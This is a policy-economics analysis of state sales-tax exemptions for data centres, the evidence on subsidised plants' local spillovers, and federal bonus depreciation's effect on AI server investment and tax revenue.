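According to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, companies choosing data-centre sites first rule out areas prone to natural disasters, then look for roads, utility lines and fibre-optic connections. The cost of electricity, which makes up about three-quarters of a typical data centre's operating expenses, matters most. Companies consider subsidies only after drawing up a shortlist. In a survey of data-centre owners by the building contractor Mortenson, only 3% ranked tax credits and local incentives as the most important factor.

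Company representatives, however, told Virginia's JLARC in interviews that incentives were among their top four considerations, and all of them said the exemption had decided their choice between sites with similar costs. They had an interest in saying so, but their answers are compatible with the survey, because a tax break that companies consider last can still decide where they build if the remaining sites are nearly equal.

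How often a subsidy changes a company's decision depends on how close the competing sites are in cost. Suppose that 100 projects are each choosing between Georgia and the best site in another state, and that both states offer the same exemption. Georgia's other costs range evenly from 10% below the rival's to 10% above, so Georgia wins 50 projects. If Georgia alone then repeals its exemption, which was worth 4% of costs, it keeps only the 30 projects for which it is more than 4% cheaper. The but-for share, meaning the share of Georgia's projects that depended on the exemption, was therefore 20 out of 50, or 40%.

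If the cost differences ranged up to 30% instead, the share would be only 13%. If they never exceeded 2%, Georgia would lose every project and the share would be 100%. The 4% saving is realistic, since Virginia's exemption was worth about 4% of the investment operators reported for fiscal 2024 and 2025.

The example also complicates the Georgia researchers' point about competition. If the rival state had no exemption, Georgia would win 70 projects with its own exemption and 50 without it, a but-for share of 29%. When the rival has one too, the share rises to 40%, because repeal would put Georgia at a disadvantage. Competition can therefore make an exemption look less successful at attracting projects while making it riskier for a state to repeal it alone.

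Sales-tax exemptions for servers are one of the best arguments that subsidies often change companies' decisions. Most states already offer one, although often only to companies that meet investment or employment targets (Walczak, 2025, *State Taxation of Data Centers*). A state without an exemption would therefore stand out as more expensive on almost any shortlist. Companies also save again each time they replace equipment under the exemption, which matters because data-centre companies typically compare costs over 15 to 20 years.

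AI may make data centre sites more interchangeable. Many data centres need to be near their customers so that data arrives quickly, but *Data Centers in Virginia* notes that training a large language model does not require this. A company can therefore consider more places for a training site, including some far from established markets. With more alternatives, the best sites should differ less in cost, so subsidies should change the company's choice more often (a higher but-for share).

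The argument that subsidies rarely change a company's decision is that the costs of power, land and fibre often differ between locations by more than the tax saving. In 2015 the property firm CBRE compared the costs of data centres in 30 US markets. Washington's JLARC, in *Data Center Equipment* (2017), reported that power made up 13% of total project costs on average but only 7% in Quincy, Washington, a small town near two hydroelectric dams. That six-percentage-point gap is larger than the 4% saving from a Virginia-sized exemption. AI chips have raised the cost of hardware since then, so power may now be a smaller share of the total.

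The availability of power matters as well as its price, because a company cannot use a site until the grid can supply it. An AI company that is short of computing capacity loses business while it waits, so a site that can open a year earlier may be worth far more to it than a few per cent off the price of its servers.

A limited electricity supply could make the but-for share for a whole state much lower than the share for individual companies. Virginia's auditor found that building enough power plants and transmission lines to meet even half of the projected demand would be difficult, and that utilities may have to delay connecting large customers. Suppose the grid can serve ten new data centres and 20 companies each want to build one. If repealing the exemption drives away a company near the front of the queue, another can take its place. Each company might truthfully say that the exemption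 influenced its decision, but the state could end up with ten data centres either way, provided enough companies would come at the full tax rate.

Even a well-documented case can leave it unclear whether a subsidy changed a company's decision. In 2009 North Carolina was the early favourite for an Apple data centre. According to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, after Apple showed more interest in Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. The tax break may have won the project, or Apple may have preferred North Carolina all along and used Virginia to get a better offer.

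### Evidence from places without an exemption

Washington State offers some of the most direct evidence, because its rules have changed several times and have differed between counties. By 2007, Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies had located data centres in rural Grant County. That December, the state's attorney general agreed with tax officials that data centres could not claim an existing sales-tax break for manufacturers. Microsoft and Yahoo stopped construction in response, according to Washington's JLARC.

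The companies reacted strongly even though the area had some of the cheapest electricity in the country and they had already committed money to the sites. This suggests that the tax mattered, but it doesn't show how much investment the state would have lost permanently. The financial crisis followed within a year and would have slowed construction anyway. Stopping work also put pressure on the legislature, which rejected a tax refund for data centres in 2008 and then created an exemption in 2010. Five businesses claimed it that year, and 15 did in 2014. The auditor could not determine to what extent cheap power and other advantages would have attracted them without the exemption.

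The exemption then lapsed for new projects, so a data centre that began construction between July 2011 and the end of March 2012 did not qualify. This gap gives only limited evidence of whether the exemption changed companies' decisions, because a company that expected the legislature to renew it could have waited a few months to start building.

Washington's cities provide a better test. The original exemption covered only rural counties. The sponsors of Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2148* (2019) argued that sales tax, which could add as much as 10% to the total cost of owning a data centre, was the main reason for the lack of growth in urban counties. They said the state was losing business to other states, particularly neighbouring Oregon, which has no sales tax.

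The state later extended a sales tax exemption to King, Pierce and Snohomish counties, the area around Seattle. Washington's JLARC found in its *2026 tax preference review* (2026) that companies have used the exemption only to refurbish existing buildings. The auditor recommended letting it expire because no new data centres had been built with it. Some of the refurbishments may have depended on the tax saving, but the sponsors seem to have been wrong that sales tax was the main obstacle to new sites.

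A 2019 evaluation found that no company had used Oklahoma's exemption for computer services and data processing in the previous five years. The evaluators suggested that poor broadband coverage had kept data centres away. In 2019 Virginia required data centres to create only half as many new jobs to qualify for its exemption in economically distressed areas as elsewhere, yet only one data centre using the exemption, Microsoft's in Mecklenburg County, had opened in such an area. Most of the others chose northern Virginia, where land was expensive but the fibre network was unusually good.

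These cases show that an exemption is rarely enough to attract data centres to a place that lacks what they need. They are weaker evidence about whether an exemption matters in places that meet those needs. Companies get the same state exemption in Northern Virginia and Mecklenburg County, so a company's choice between them shows little about whether it would have built outside Virginia without the exemption.

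Repeals and pauses in states with large data-centre industries should eventually provide better evidence. Ohio's pause is especially useful because the state was attracting billions of dollars of investment and has neighbours that still offer exemptions. Early construction figures could be misleading, since companies that already have land, power and tax certificates may keep building while others wait to see whether the exemption returns. Announcements of new sites should respond sooner, but researchers will need to separate cancelled or delayed projects from those that moved to Indiana or Pennsylvania.

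## What subsidised factories and offices did for their regions

Even when a subsidy brings in a project, the subsidy's value depends on what the project adds to the local economy. Economists know most about factories, because US counties have competed for them for decades and the Census Bureau collects production data from individual plants. Studies measure the jobs at the site and the spillovers, meaning gains or losses to other firms and residents. Spillovers are central to the economic case for a subsidy because a company chooses a site for its own profit and ignores what its neighbours gain. A subsidy that reflects those gains can steer the company to a place where it does more good.

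### Counties that narrowly won a plant

A county that attracts a large factory was probably already growing faster than most, so comparing it with an average county would overstate the factory's effect. In *Bidding for Industrial Plants*, Greenstone and Moretti (2003) instead compared each winning county with the runner-up. They took the counties' names from a regular feature in *Site Selection*, a corporate property magazine, on how companies had chosen sites for "Million Dollar Plants".

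BMW's first US factory is their best-known example. The company considered 250 sites, cut the list to 20 counties and ended with two finalists, Greenville-Spartanburg in South Carolina and Omaha in Nebraska. South Carolina won in 1992 with incentives worth about $115 million. Omaha had passed nearly the whole selection process, so its later growth should show roughly how Greenville would have done without BMW.

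Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010), in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, used this design to study factories that were already in the county when the new one opened. Their sample covers 47 openings from the early 1980s to the early 1990s. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labour, equipment, buildings and materials. In simplified form, they estimated:

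log output = effect of inputs + θ × (winning county, after the opening) + controls

The controls remove lasting differences between plants and any shock that affected a whole industry in a given year. θ is then the change in productivity in winning counties minus the change in runner-up counties.

For seven years before the openings, productivity followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards it was 4.8% higher on average in the winning counties, and the gap reached 12% after five years. The 12% gap amounted to about $430 million of extra output a year in the average winning county, nearly as much as the new plant produced.

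The gains went mainly to factories similar to the new plant. Those in the same broad industry became 17% more productive, while the estimate for other industries was 3.3% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gains were also larger where workers often moved between the factory's industry and the new plant's, or where the two industries used similar technology. Buying from the new plant or selling to it made little difference. Greenstone and colleagues found no comparable gain from ten openings in retail and wholesale trade.

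Some of the gain from higher productivity went to workers. Wages for comparable workers rose by 2.7%, which added about 0.6% to manufacturers' costs. In the economists' model, new firms keep arriving until higher wages and land prices cancel out the advantage of the location. In the long run, the benefit therefore goes to local workers and landowners, and existing firms are no more profitable than before.

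Of the 45 openings with separate estimates, 27 had a positive effect on existing plants and 18 a negative one, so a county bidding for a single factory is taking a considerable risk. The headline estimates give more weight to large plants. With every plant counted equally, the average gain drops to 1.5% and the five-year gain to 0.7%, neither clearly different from zero. The 12% estimate falls to 4.9% if the economists date each opening from the magazine article.

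θ measures a plant's effect on its county, whatever brought the plant there, so even a reliable estimate would not show the return on a subsidy. The magazine also often omitted the size of the incentives. To work out what a subsidy achieved, a government would have to multiply the gain by the but-for share, which is the proportion of plants that would not have come without the subsidy.

### Doubts about the runner-ups

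The 12% gain mostly reflects productivity in the runner-up counties, which kept falling after the openings while productivity in the winning counties levelled off. A before-and-after comparison of the winning counties alone would have shown almost no effect, so the result is reliable only if the runner-ups are a good comparison.

In a preliminary 2013 draft, *Identifying the Economic Development Effects of Million Dollar Facilities*, the economist Carlianne Patrick checked the last ten cases on that list against company statements and press reports. Patrick could identify the real rival in nine cases, and the list named that rival in only two. More than a third of the "losing" counties on the full list were places where the company was closing an existing operation. For example, the manufacturer Transkrit chose Roanoke, Virginia, after looking at 25 sites in Virginia and North Carolina, but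 the list names Westchester, New York, the county it was leaving, as the runner-up. A county that has just lost a factory is likely to do worse afterwards for that reason alone, which makes the winner look better by comparison.

Patrick doubts the BMW case too. Documents from the time suggest that the company wanted a site near the east coast, preferably in the South, and that Nebraska's offer mainly served to push up South Carolina's. Glazer and Kumamoto (2020) found that companies choosing between finalists tended to pick states offering smaller incentives. This is probably because less attractive places have to offer more. If so, the runners-up were weaker locations in ways that could also affect the growth of their existing factories.

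Patrick instead matched each winner with counties 50 to 100 miles away that had similar populations, earnings and industries three years before the announcement. The table compares the two approaches. Patrick matched the counties in several ways, and the ranges cover the statistically significant results.

| Change in winning counties | Against listed runner-ups | Against similar nearby counties |
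|---|---|---|
| Number of manufacturing plants | +7% | No clear change |
| Manufacturing output, including the new plant | +21% | +10% to +13% |
| Earnings per worker | No clear change | About +3% |
| Local governments' own revenue | +11% | No clear change |
| Local government debt | +23% | +21% to +25% |

The new plant alone accounted for at least 9% of a winning county's manufacturing output, so the matched comparison shows little growth at other factories. Patrick estimates that the spillovers were closer to 3% than to 12%.

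The budget figures are more relevant to whether a subsidy pays for itself. Under both comparisons, local debt grew by more than a fifth, and Patrick found no sign that winning counties had used a surplus to cut taxes or improve services. The debt is not simply a loss, since borrowing can pay for roads and schools that last for decades. Patrick still concluded in the published version, *Identifying The Local Economic Development Effects Of Million Dollar Facilities* (2016), that a large plant brings a modest increase in new activity and no fiscal surplus for the county.

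More recent work supports a moderate spillover. In *Propagation and Amplification of Local Productivity Spillovers*, Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 47 openings using a sample with more small factories. Existing plants in the winning locations became 4% more productive and employed 3.5% more people, compared with plants in the runner-up locations. The productivity result barely changed when every plant was counted equally, which makes it less likely that only the largest plants gained. However, the runner-up locations came from the same list, so Patrick's objection still applies to this estimate.

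Another result from Giroud and colleagues depends less on the comparison with runner-up counties. Some companies with a plant in the winning county also had plants elsewhere, often hundreds of miles away. Productivity at those distant plants rose by about 2%, even when the researchers compared them with plants of other multi-county companies in the same place and industry instead of using the runner-ups. The companies seem to have learned something from the newcomer and applied it at their other sites. Those gains benefit the country but not the county that paid the subsidy.

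They also found that the local effect faded with distance, from 4.3% within 50 miles to 2.7% between 50 and 100 miles, with no clear effect beyond that. Patrick's comparison counties were in the 50-to-100-mile range, so they may have gained too, which would make her estimate of the effect too small. This cannot explain much of the disagreement, because Patrick got similar results using comparison counties 100 to 250 miles away.

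A productivity gain of 3% to 5% for factories close to a large new one is therefore more believable than 12%, at least for the plants of the 1980s and early 1990s. Even that may be too high for heavily subsidised projects. *Agglomeration Spillovers and Persistence*, a 2022 Census Bureau working paper, used confidential plant records to compare winning counties with similar ones. It found little evidence that the average heavily subsidised plant made nearby plants significantly more productive.

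### Deals from 2002 to 2017

The most useful evidence on recent subsidies is *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020), which examines 543 deals between state or local governments and individual companies. The deals cover technology and skilled services as well as manufacturing. On average, a company received $178 million and promised about 1,500 jobs, or roughly $120,000 per promised job.

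Around that average, subsidies ranged from $13,300 per job at the 10th percentile to $1 million at the 90th. Makers of basic chemicals, whose plants need a lot of equipment and few workers, received more than $950,000 per job. Poorer counties also gave more, with over $350,000 per job where average wages were below $40,000 and less than $100,000 per job where they were above $100,000.

If incentives change at most 25% of decisions, the top of Bartik's range, the average cost of $120,000 per promised job becomes at least $480,000 per additional job. Slattery and Zidar express each deal as a ten-year total, so a promised job costs about $12,000 a year. By comparison, Virginia's data-centre exemption cost about $207,000 per direct job in 2025 alone.

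Tennessee's 2008 deal with Volkswagen shows how hard it is to check officials' job forecasts using a single case. State and local governments offered $558 million for a car plant in Chattanooga with 2,000 jobs, and the state predicted that it would create 14,000 jobs in all. Employment in transport-equipment manufacturing in the county rose by about 2,750. The gain appears closer to 4,000 when compared with the runner-up, Huntsville in Alabama, because Huntsville lost jobs in the recession. But the same comparison shows a loss of almost 8,800 jobs in total employment, which Volkswagen is very unlikely to have caused. The two counties differ in too many ways for one comparison to reveal spillovers.

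On average across many deals, employment in the subsidised company's industry was about 1,500 higher in the winning county than in the runner-up after the deal. That is almost exactly the number of jobs the average company promised, so the gain was probably mostly the project's own jobs. Slattery and Zidar found no strong evidence of growth in other industries or in the share of residents with a job. House prices, which should rise as a place becomes more prosperous, fell by about 4% relative to runner-up counties, although the decline may have begun before the deals.

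Their result does not rule out wider gains. The average winning county had about 400,000 residents, so another 1,500 jobs across its shops, restaurants and suppliers would raise total employment by less than 1%. Other differences between two counties could easily hide an effect that small. Some of the companies may also have named implausible runners-up to improve their bargaining position, a problem Patrick also found in the older list.

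The difference from the older studies seems to come from how the projects were chosen. When Slattery and Zidar applied their method to plants from the earlier samples, they did find growth beyond the plant's own industry. Researchers had selected those plants because the investments were large, whereas Slattery and Zidar selected deals because the subsidies were large. As subsidies have become more common, their size has become less closely related to the size of the investment. A government therefore cannot assume that a heavily subsidised project will bring the spillovers of a large investment.

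The jobs may also go to people from elsewhere. *Who Benefits from Million Dollar Plants?* covers large plants announced between 2000 and 2015. People working in the counties that won a plant became 1.2% more likely to work in its industry than people in the runner-up counties, but people who already lived in the winning counties were no more likely to have a job. The plants apparently hired mainly from outside the county, which adds to the cost of local services.

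### Why small firms respond more than large ones

Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and Van Reenen (2019) estimated the effects of British regional grants without relying on runners-up. Firms in certain areas could apply for help with investment, and European rules determined which areas qualified. The study used changes in those rules, which could make an area gain or lose eligibility without any change in its firms' plans.

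According to Slattery and Zidar's summary, the grants raised employment and wages but not productivity, and the effects were concentrated among the smallest firms. Larger firms could take the money without changing their behaviour. A likely explanation is that small firms have less access to finance. A grant may let a small firm expand when no bank will lend for a profitable project. A large company can usually fund any project it expects to be profitable, so a grant often just refunds part of the cost.

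This is a serious problem for data-centre subsidies, because the main recipients are among the largest companies in the world. Other US subsidies also go mostly to big companies. More than 30% of new establishments with over 1,000 employees received a deal of the kind Slattery and Zidar studied, compared with fewer than 0.2% of those with under 250.

The British result only partly applies to data-centre exemptions. The grants supported investment in areas where many of the firms already operated, while the exemptions are meant to influence where a company locates a project that could go elsewhere. A company with sites in many states may find it easier than a small firm to move a project in response to a subsidy. According to Slattery and Zidar, Slattery's earlier research found that subsidy deals changed where the largest establishments located, but a study by Mast found that tax exemptions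 had limited effects on mobile firms within New York State.

Criscuolo and colleagues' finding is therefore most relevant to whether subsidies pay for themselves nationally. A subsidy can move a data centre from one state to another while the country pays for investment it would have got anyway.

### Local multipliers

Officials often justify a subsidy by pointing to the further jobs a project will support. A local multiplier measures this effect, and Moretti's 2010 research helped make it a standard part of the debate. The idea is that businesses such as car plants bring money into a region by selling mostly to customers elsewhere. Their employees spend part of their wages at local shops, restaurants and clinics, which then hire more people.

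Suppose that a project adds Y dollars a year to local incomes, and that people spend a fraction c of each extra dollar on things produced locally. The first round of spending adds cY to other residents' incomes, the next adds c²Y, and so on. The total is:

Y + cY + c²Y + … = Y / (1 − c)

If c is one third, each dollar of initial income becomes $1.50. Y includes the project's payroll and the wages and profits it generates at local suppliers. It excludes money spent on equipment from elsewhere, which becomes income for workers and shareholders there.

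Two projects of equal cost can therefore have very different effects on local income. Volkswagen's plant cost almost $1 billion and was expected to pay 2,000 workers about $100 million a year. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, Virginia's data-centre operators reported about 35 net new direct jobs for every $1 billion they invested. At the average salary of nearly $120,000, those jobs pay about $4.2 million a year in total. If c is one third, $1 billion of investment would add about $150 million a year to local income from the car plant and $6 million from the data centres, before counting suppliers. This somewhat understates the effect of new data centres, because some of the investment in Virginia replaced old servers at existing sites, but correcting for that would leave most of the gap.

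A car factory is also more likely than a data centre to create work for local suppliers. Car makers often draw parts manufacturers to the same area, and Tennessee promised extra tax credits to any that settled near Volkswagen. A data centre's most expensive purchases are chips and servers, which few host regions make. Its main local purchases are temporary construction work and electricity, which may come from plants outside the county. The county can also spend property tax on teachers or road crews, but an abatement reduces that income.

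Forecasts of the multiplier vary widely. Local officials expected BMW's 2,000 jobs to bring another 2,000, while Tennessee expected Volkswagen's 2,000 to bring another 12,000. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, has estimated that each job at a car plant brings 14 more. If effects that large were typical, Slattery and Zidar should have found clear growth outside the subsidised industries. The formula above also overstates the gain when workers are scarce, because a new employer then takes staff from other local firms and pushes up wages and rents.

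### How data centres compare

Data centres closely resemble these older projects in how companies choose sites and how governments reward them. In both cases, large, profitable companies draw up a shortlist, negotiate with several places and sell most of what they produce to customers elsewhere. The evidence on the older projects is therefore a reasonable guide to data centres. It indicates that winning a project rarely produces a budget surplus and that large firms often take subsidies without changing their plans. The closest match in Slattery and Zidar's sample is probably the chemical plant, which also has a lot of equipment, few employees and a high subsidy per job.

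New plants brought wider gains to factories that shared workers and technology with them, and data centres mostly lack these links. A data centre employs few people, and its technicians are unlikely to take new production methods to a nearby food processor or furniture maker. A cluster such as northern Virginia's may be an exception, because electricians, engineers and specialist contractors can move between sites and make each one cheaper to build and run. But the companies that gain are largely other data-centre operators, many of which are also exempt from sales tax.

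An AI developer's research office has almost the opposite mix to a data centre, with high salaries, little equipment on site and staff who often move between employers. The findings on payroll, shared workers and shared technology suggest that such an office would benefit its neighbours more than a data centre of the same cost, although nearly all the direct measurements come from manufacturing.

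## What national tax breaks on investment have done

State exemptions mostly influence where in the country a company builds. A national tax break on equipment applies in every state, so its effects are better evidence of whether subsidies increase investment overall. The main one in the United States, known as expensing or bonus depreciation, lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year they start using it.

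### The value of an immediate write-off

Companies deduct wages at once, but tax law has normally made them deduct the cost of equipment over several years. Computers follow a five-year schedule, which runs over six tax years because the rules treat purchases as made mid-year. The table applies that schedule to $1 billion of servers at the federal corporate tax rate of 21%. The last column discounts future tax savings at 7% a year, the rate used in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017).

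| Years after purchase | Deduction | Tax saved | Present value of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $42.0 million | $42.0 million |
| 1 | $320 million | $67.2 million | $62.8 million |
| 2 | $192 million | $40.3 million | $35.2 million |
| 3 | $115 million | $24.2 million | $19.7 million |
| 4 | $115 million | $24.2 million | $18.5 million |
| 5 | $58 million | $12.1 million | $8.6 million |
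| Total | $1 billion | $210 million | $187 million |

With an immediate write-off, the company saves the whole $210 million in the first year. The total saving is the same, but getting it sooner is worth about $23 million, or 2.3% of the servers' price. At a 4% discount rate, the gain would be $14 million. By comparison, Ohio's sales-tax exemption saves $57.5 million on the same purchase, or about $45 million after federal tax.

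The first year's tax bill changes far more than these figures show. The company saves $210 million instead of $42 million, so it pays $168 million less that year and more in each of the next five. But if it buys another $1 billion of servers every year, the deduction for the new servers makes up for the deductions it has already used on older ones. After five years it has postponed $378 million of tax, which it has to pay only when its purchases fall. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a liberal research group, compares this to an interest-free loan that can last indefinitely.

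### The 2025 law and what companies have saved

The 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, but this write-off began to shrink in 2023. By 2025 companies could deduct only 40% immediately and the rest on the normal schedule. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full write-off for equipment that companies acquire and start using after January 19 of that year, according to its Joint Committee on Taxation (2025). Servers qualify, but the buildings that house them usually don't, because companies must deduct the cost of commercial buildings over 39 years.

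For $1 billion of servers installed in 2025, the new law added about $14 million in present value, less than the write-off's full $23 million, because the old rules still allowed part of the write-off. For the same amount installed in 2027, the law adds the full $23 million, because the old allowance would have ended after 2026.

The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the permanent write-off would reduce federal revenue by $362.7 billion over fiscal 2025 to 2034. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports a second official estimate of $219 billion, which assumes that existing tax cuts would have continued anyway. Both estimates cover every industry. Technology companies, a group that includes telephone companies and chipmakers, claimed about a fifth of corporate bonus depreciation in 2022.

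AI spending has probably raised the cost since then. Business investment in the second quarter of 2026 was $178 billion higher than the Congressional Budget Office had projected (Faler 2026, *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*).

Large technology companies have disclosed sharp falls in their tax bills. Amazon's federal income tax payments fell from $7 billion to $2.8 billion in a year when its US profit rose by 44.5% to $89.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that its current tax bill was $2.5 billion, down from $14.1 billion. Gardner (2026) calculated in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9% of their 2025 US profits in federal income tax.

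Those totals include other tax breaks, such as the deduction for research. In its filing, Meta attributes a $5 billion reduction in federal tax specifically to accelerated depreciation, according to Quartz. Company disclosures are so patchy that Senate Democrats wrote to Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft in September 2026 to ask how much the law had saved them on AI data centres (Almazora, 2026, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*).

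Amazon responded to the criticism by saying that the law "ultimately doesn't change the amount of tax we pay", in a statement to Yahoo Finance that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. This is true of the write-off on any single purchase, so the first-year saving greatly overstates the subsidy. In the example, the company's first-year tax saving is seven times what the write-off is worth. But if a company's equipment spending keeps growing, it postpones more tax every year, and the government has to borrow in the meantime.

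The effect on the federal budget is already large. Corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion (24%) in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for February 2026* (2026) had already linked a similar fall to the larger investment deductions. Faler points out that many companies had also just finished paying a one-time tax on overseas profits, and that tariffs and tariff refunds make the comparison harder. Forecasters will not know how much AI contributed until they see companies' annual tax returns.

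Supporters of the law read the budget figures differently. The House Budget Committee's *New CBO Report Highlights Revenue Gains from One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026) credits the law's "pro-growth" policies with a $50 billion increase in the forecast for revenue other than tariffs. That forecast includes individual income and payroll taxes, and the increase shows only that revenue beat an earlier forecast, not that it exceeded what the government would have collected without the law.

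### What earlier write-offs did to investment and jobs

Congress introduced bonus depreciation in two earlier downturns, allowing companies to immediately write off 30% and then 50% of equipment costs between 2001 and 2004, and 50% and later 100% from 2008. Zwick and Mahon used tax returns from more than 120,000 firms to measure the effect on investment. They compared industries, because Congress had acted when the economy was weak and a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. An immediate write-off is worth more for equipment that companies would otherwise deduct over many years. Deducting the cost of a telephone line at once brings some deductions forward by more than a decade, while the cost of a computer would soon be deducted anyway. If the policy worked, industries that buy long-lived equipment should have increased their investment more than the others.

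Industries that gained more from the write-off raised their qualifying investment relative to industries that gained less, by 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and investment that did not qualify for the write-off showed no effect. Both results make it less likely that some other change in those industries was responsible.

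Small firms responded 95% more than big ones. Firms that held little cash or paid no dividends also responded more, which suggests that the money helped firms that found it hard to borrow. The clearest evidence that immediate cash matters is Zwick and Mahon's finding that firms with tax losses did not respond at all, even though they could save the deduction and use it against later profits.

The study measures how much more some industries invested than others, so it cannot show the effect on the whole economy. Part of the response may also have come from companies buying next year's equipment early, before the tax breaks were due to expire. The permanent write-off of 2025 gives them no reason to do that.

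Two studies found that bonus depreciation raised employment, even though companies can use new machines to replace workers. *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2020) compared US counties by how much their industries gained from the tax break. Employment and total earnings rose in the counties that gained more, but earnings per worker did not. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis and colleagues, 2021) found much the same in Census Bureau records of individual manufacturing plants. Plants that benefited more bought more equipment and hired more production workers, but their wages and productivity did not rise.

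These results are good evidence that the write-off did not destroy factory jobs. They provide little evidence about data centres, which need few workers relative to the amount of equipment they hold.

### The 2017 tax law

The 2017 law cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and raised the share of eligible investment that firms could write off immediately from 50% to 100%. Its supporters predicted that growth would recover some of the cost. *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024) reviews the evidence on the law's effects.

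Companies that received larger tax cuts invested more. A company with an average tax cut invested about 20% more than one with no change. To estimate the effect on total corporate investment, the economists used three methods: a model of the economy built on these company-level responses, a comparison with similar foreign companies, and a comparison with stock analysts' forecasts from before the law passed. The estimated increases range from 8% to 14%.

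The revenue results were much worse. In the model, the law immediately reduced corporate tax revenue by about 40%, and the loss was still 41% after ten years, despite the additional investment. Higher wages and payments to shareholders raised individual income tax revenue, but this offset only 1.5% of the loss in the first year and 6.3%, or about six cents per dollar, by the tenth. The gain in output was larger, at roughly two-thirds of a dollar for each dollar of revenue lost over the decade. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated that wages would rise by about $750 a year per worker in the long run, compared with the $4,000 to $9,000 that the White House's economic advisers had predicted.

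The law's provisions differed widely in how much capital they added per dollar of lost revenue. On their own, the rate cuts increased corporate capital by 3.4% over ten years and reduced corporate tax revenue by about a third. All the provisions together increased capital by 5.9% and reduced revenue by 41%. The rest of the law, including the write-off, therefore supplied more than 40% of the additional capital for about a fifth of the cost.

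A lower corporate tax rate is expensive because it also applies to profits from factories and software that companies had already paid for. A write-off applies only to new purchases, so less of the money rewards past decisions. This is the best argument for choosing a write-off over other corporate tax cuts, but it does not show that the write-off pays for itself.

### Why more investment need not bring more revenue

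A write-off gives the government something like a share in each project. At a 21% tax rate, the government contributes 21% of the equipment's price through lower tax, then collects 21% of the income the equipment earns.

Suppose $1 billion of servers will earn income with a present value of $1 billion. With the write-off, the company saves $210 million in tax immediately and later pays tax worth $210 million, so it breaks even. On the five-year schedule, its deductions would be worth only $187 million, and it would lose $23 million. The write-off therefore makes the purchase viable, but the government collects no net corporate tax on it in present value.

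Now suppose the servers will earn $1.3 billion. The company pays tax worth $273 million on those earnings and saves $210 million through the write-off, leaving the government with $63 million. On the five-year schedule, the government would have received $86 million, and the company would still have bought the servers because it would have made a profit. The write-off therefore costs the government $23 million without affecting the company's decision.

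Corporate tax on the profits from additional purchases therefore cannot cover what the government loses on purchases companies would have made anyway, at least if the government discounts future money at the same rate as the company. The government can recover any of this loss only through taxes on wages, shareholders' income or the profits of other businesses that benefit. Under the 2017 law, those taxes covered little of the loss.

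Many economists still support expensing because a tax that collects so little from break-even projects does not discourage investment, but still takes a share of large profits. If AI turns out to be as lucrative as its investors hope, the government can still tax most of those gains despite the write-off.

Borrowing complicates the argument because companies can also deduct interest, up to a limit. A five-year loan of $1 billion at 6%, with equal repayments of principal each year, carries $180 million of interest, and deducting it saves another $38 million of tax. The project that would have broken even then receives a net subsidy, unless the lender pays as much tax on the interest. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* warns that the tax code encourages companies to borrow to build AI data centres, which raises financial risk. Gale, Looney and Patel propose allowing the write-off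 for all investment but ending the deduction for interest.

### How far the results carry over to AI companies

Servers are among the assets that gain least from an immediate write-off. Zwick and Mahon used industries that mainly bought short-lived equipment, such as computers, as their comparison group because bonus depreciation changed those industries' taxes so little. The largest buyers of AI servers are also big, profitable companies, the kind that responded least to the tax break. Yet companies making over $1 billion a year claimed more than 80% of corporate bonus depreciation from 2018 to 2022, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025).

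Smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips may respond more to these tax breaks, if they have taxable profits. An AI developer that is still losing money cannot yet use the deduction.

The write-off reduces the after-tax cost of $1 billion of AI servers from $813 million to $790 million, or by 2.8%. Economists often assume that a 1% fall in the cost of capital raises the amount of capital companies want by up to 1%. On that basis, as a rough estimate, about $28 million of every $1 billion spent on servers would not have been spent without the write-off, a but-for share of about 3%. The government gives up about $22 million on purchases companies would have made anyway, or 80 cents for each additional dollar of investment. If companies responded three times as strongly, which Zwick and Mahon's unusually large estimates make conceivable, the but-for share would be about 8% and the cost per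 additional dollar would be below 30 cents.

Even the higher figure is far below the 30% to 90% that researchers have estimated for state exemptions. The difference is plausible because a company can avoid one state's tax by building in another state, but it has fewer alternatives to building in the United States.

Shortages could reduce the response further. If chipmakers are already selling everything they can produce, a tax break that lets buyers pay more will mostly raise the price of chips, and part of the subsidy will go to the chipmakers. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues assume in their model that this does not happen. They cite one study that found large price increases after earlier tax incentives and another that sharply disputed that finding. For AI chips, the assumption looks doubtful in the short run, although high prices should eventually lead to more production. A write-off also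 does not speed up a connection to the electricity grid.

Companies can also write off imported equipment, except for certain goods the president has excluded by executive order. Factories in Asia make most advanced AI chips, so much of the immediate income from their sale goes abroad. American chip designers keep part of it, though, and the United States can gain later from what servers using the chips produce.

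The 2026 debate is largely about the but-for share. Matthew Gardner of ITEP told Politico that the idea that tax law is driving the AI boom "doesn't pass the laugh test", because companies are building in the hope of very large profits. The size of the tax saving supports this view, since spending by the largest companies has grown far faster than a 2.8% fall in costs could explain. Some projects with thin margins may still depend on the write-off.

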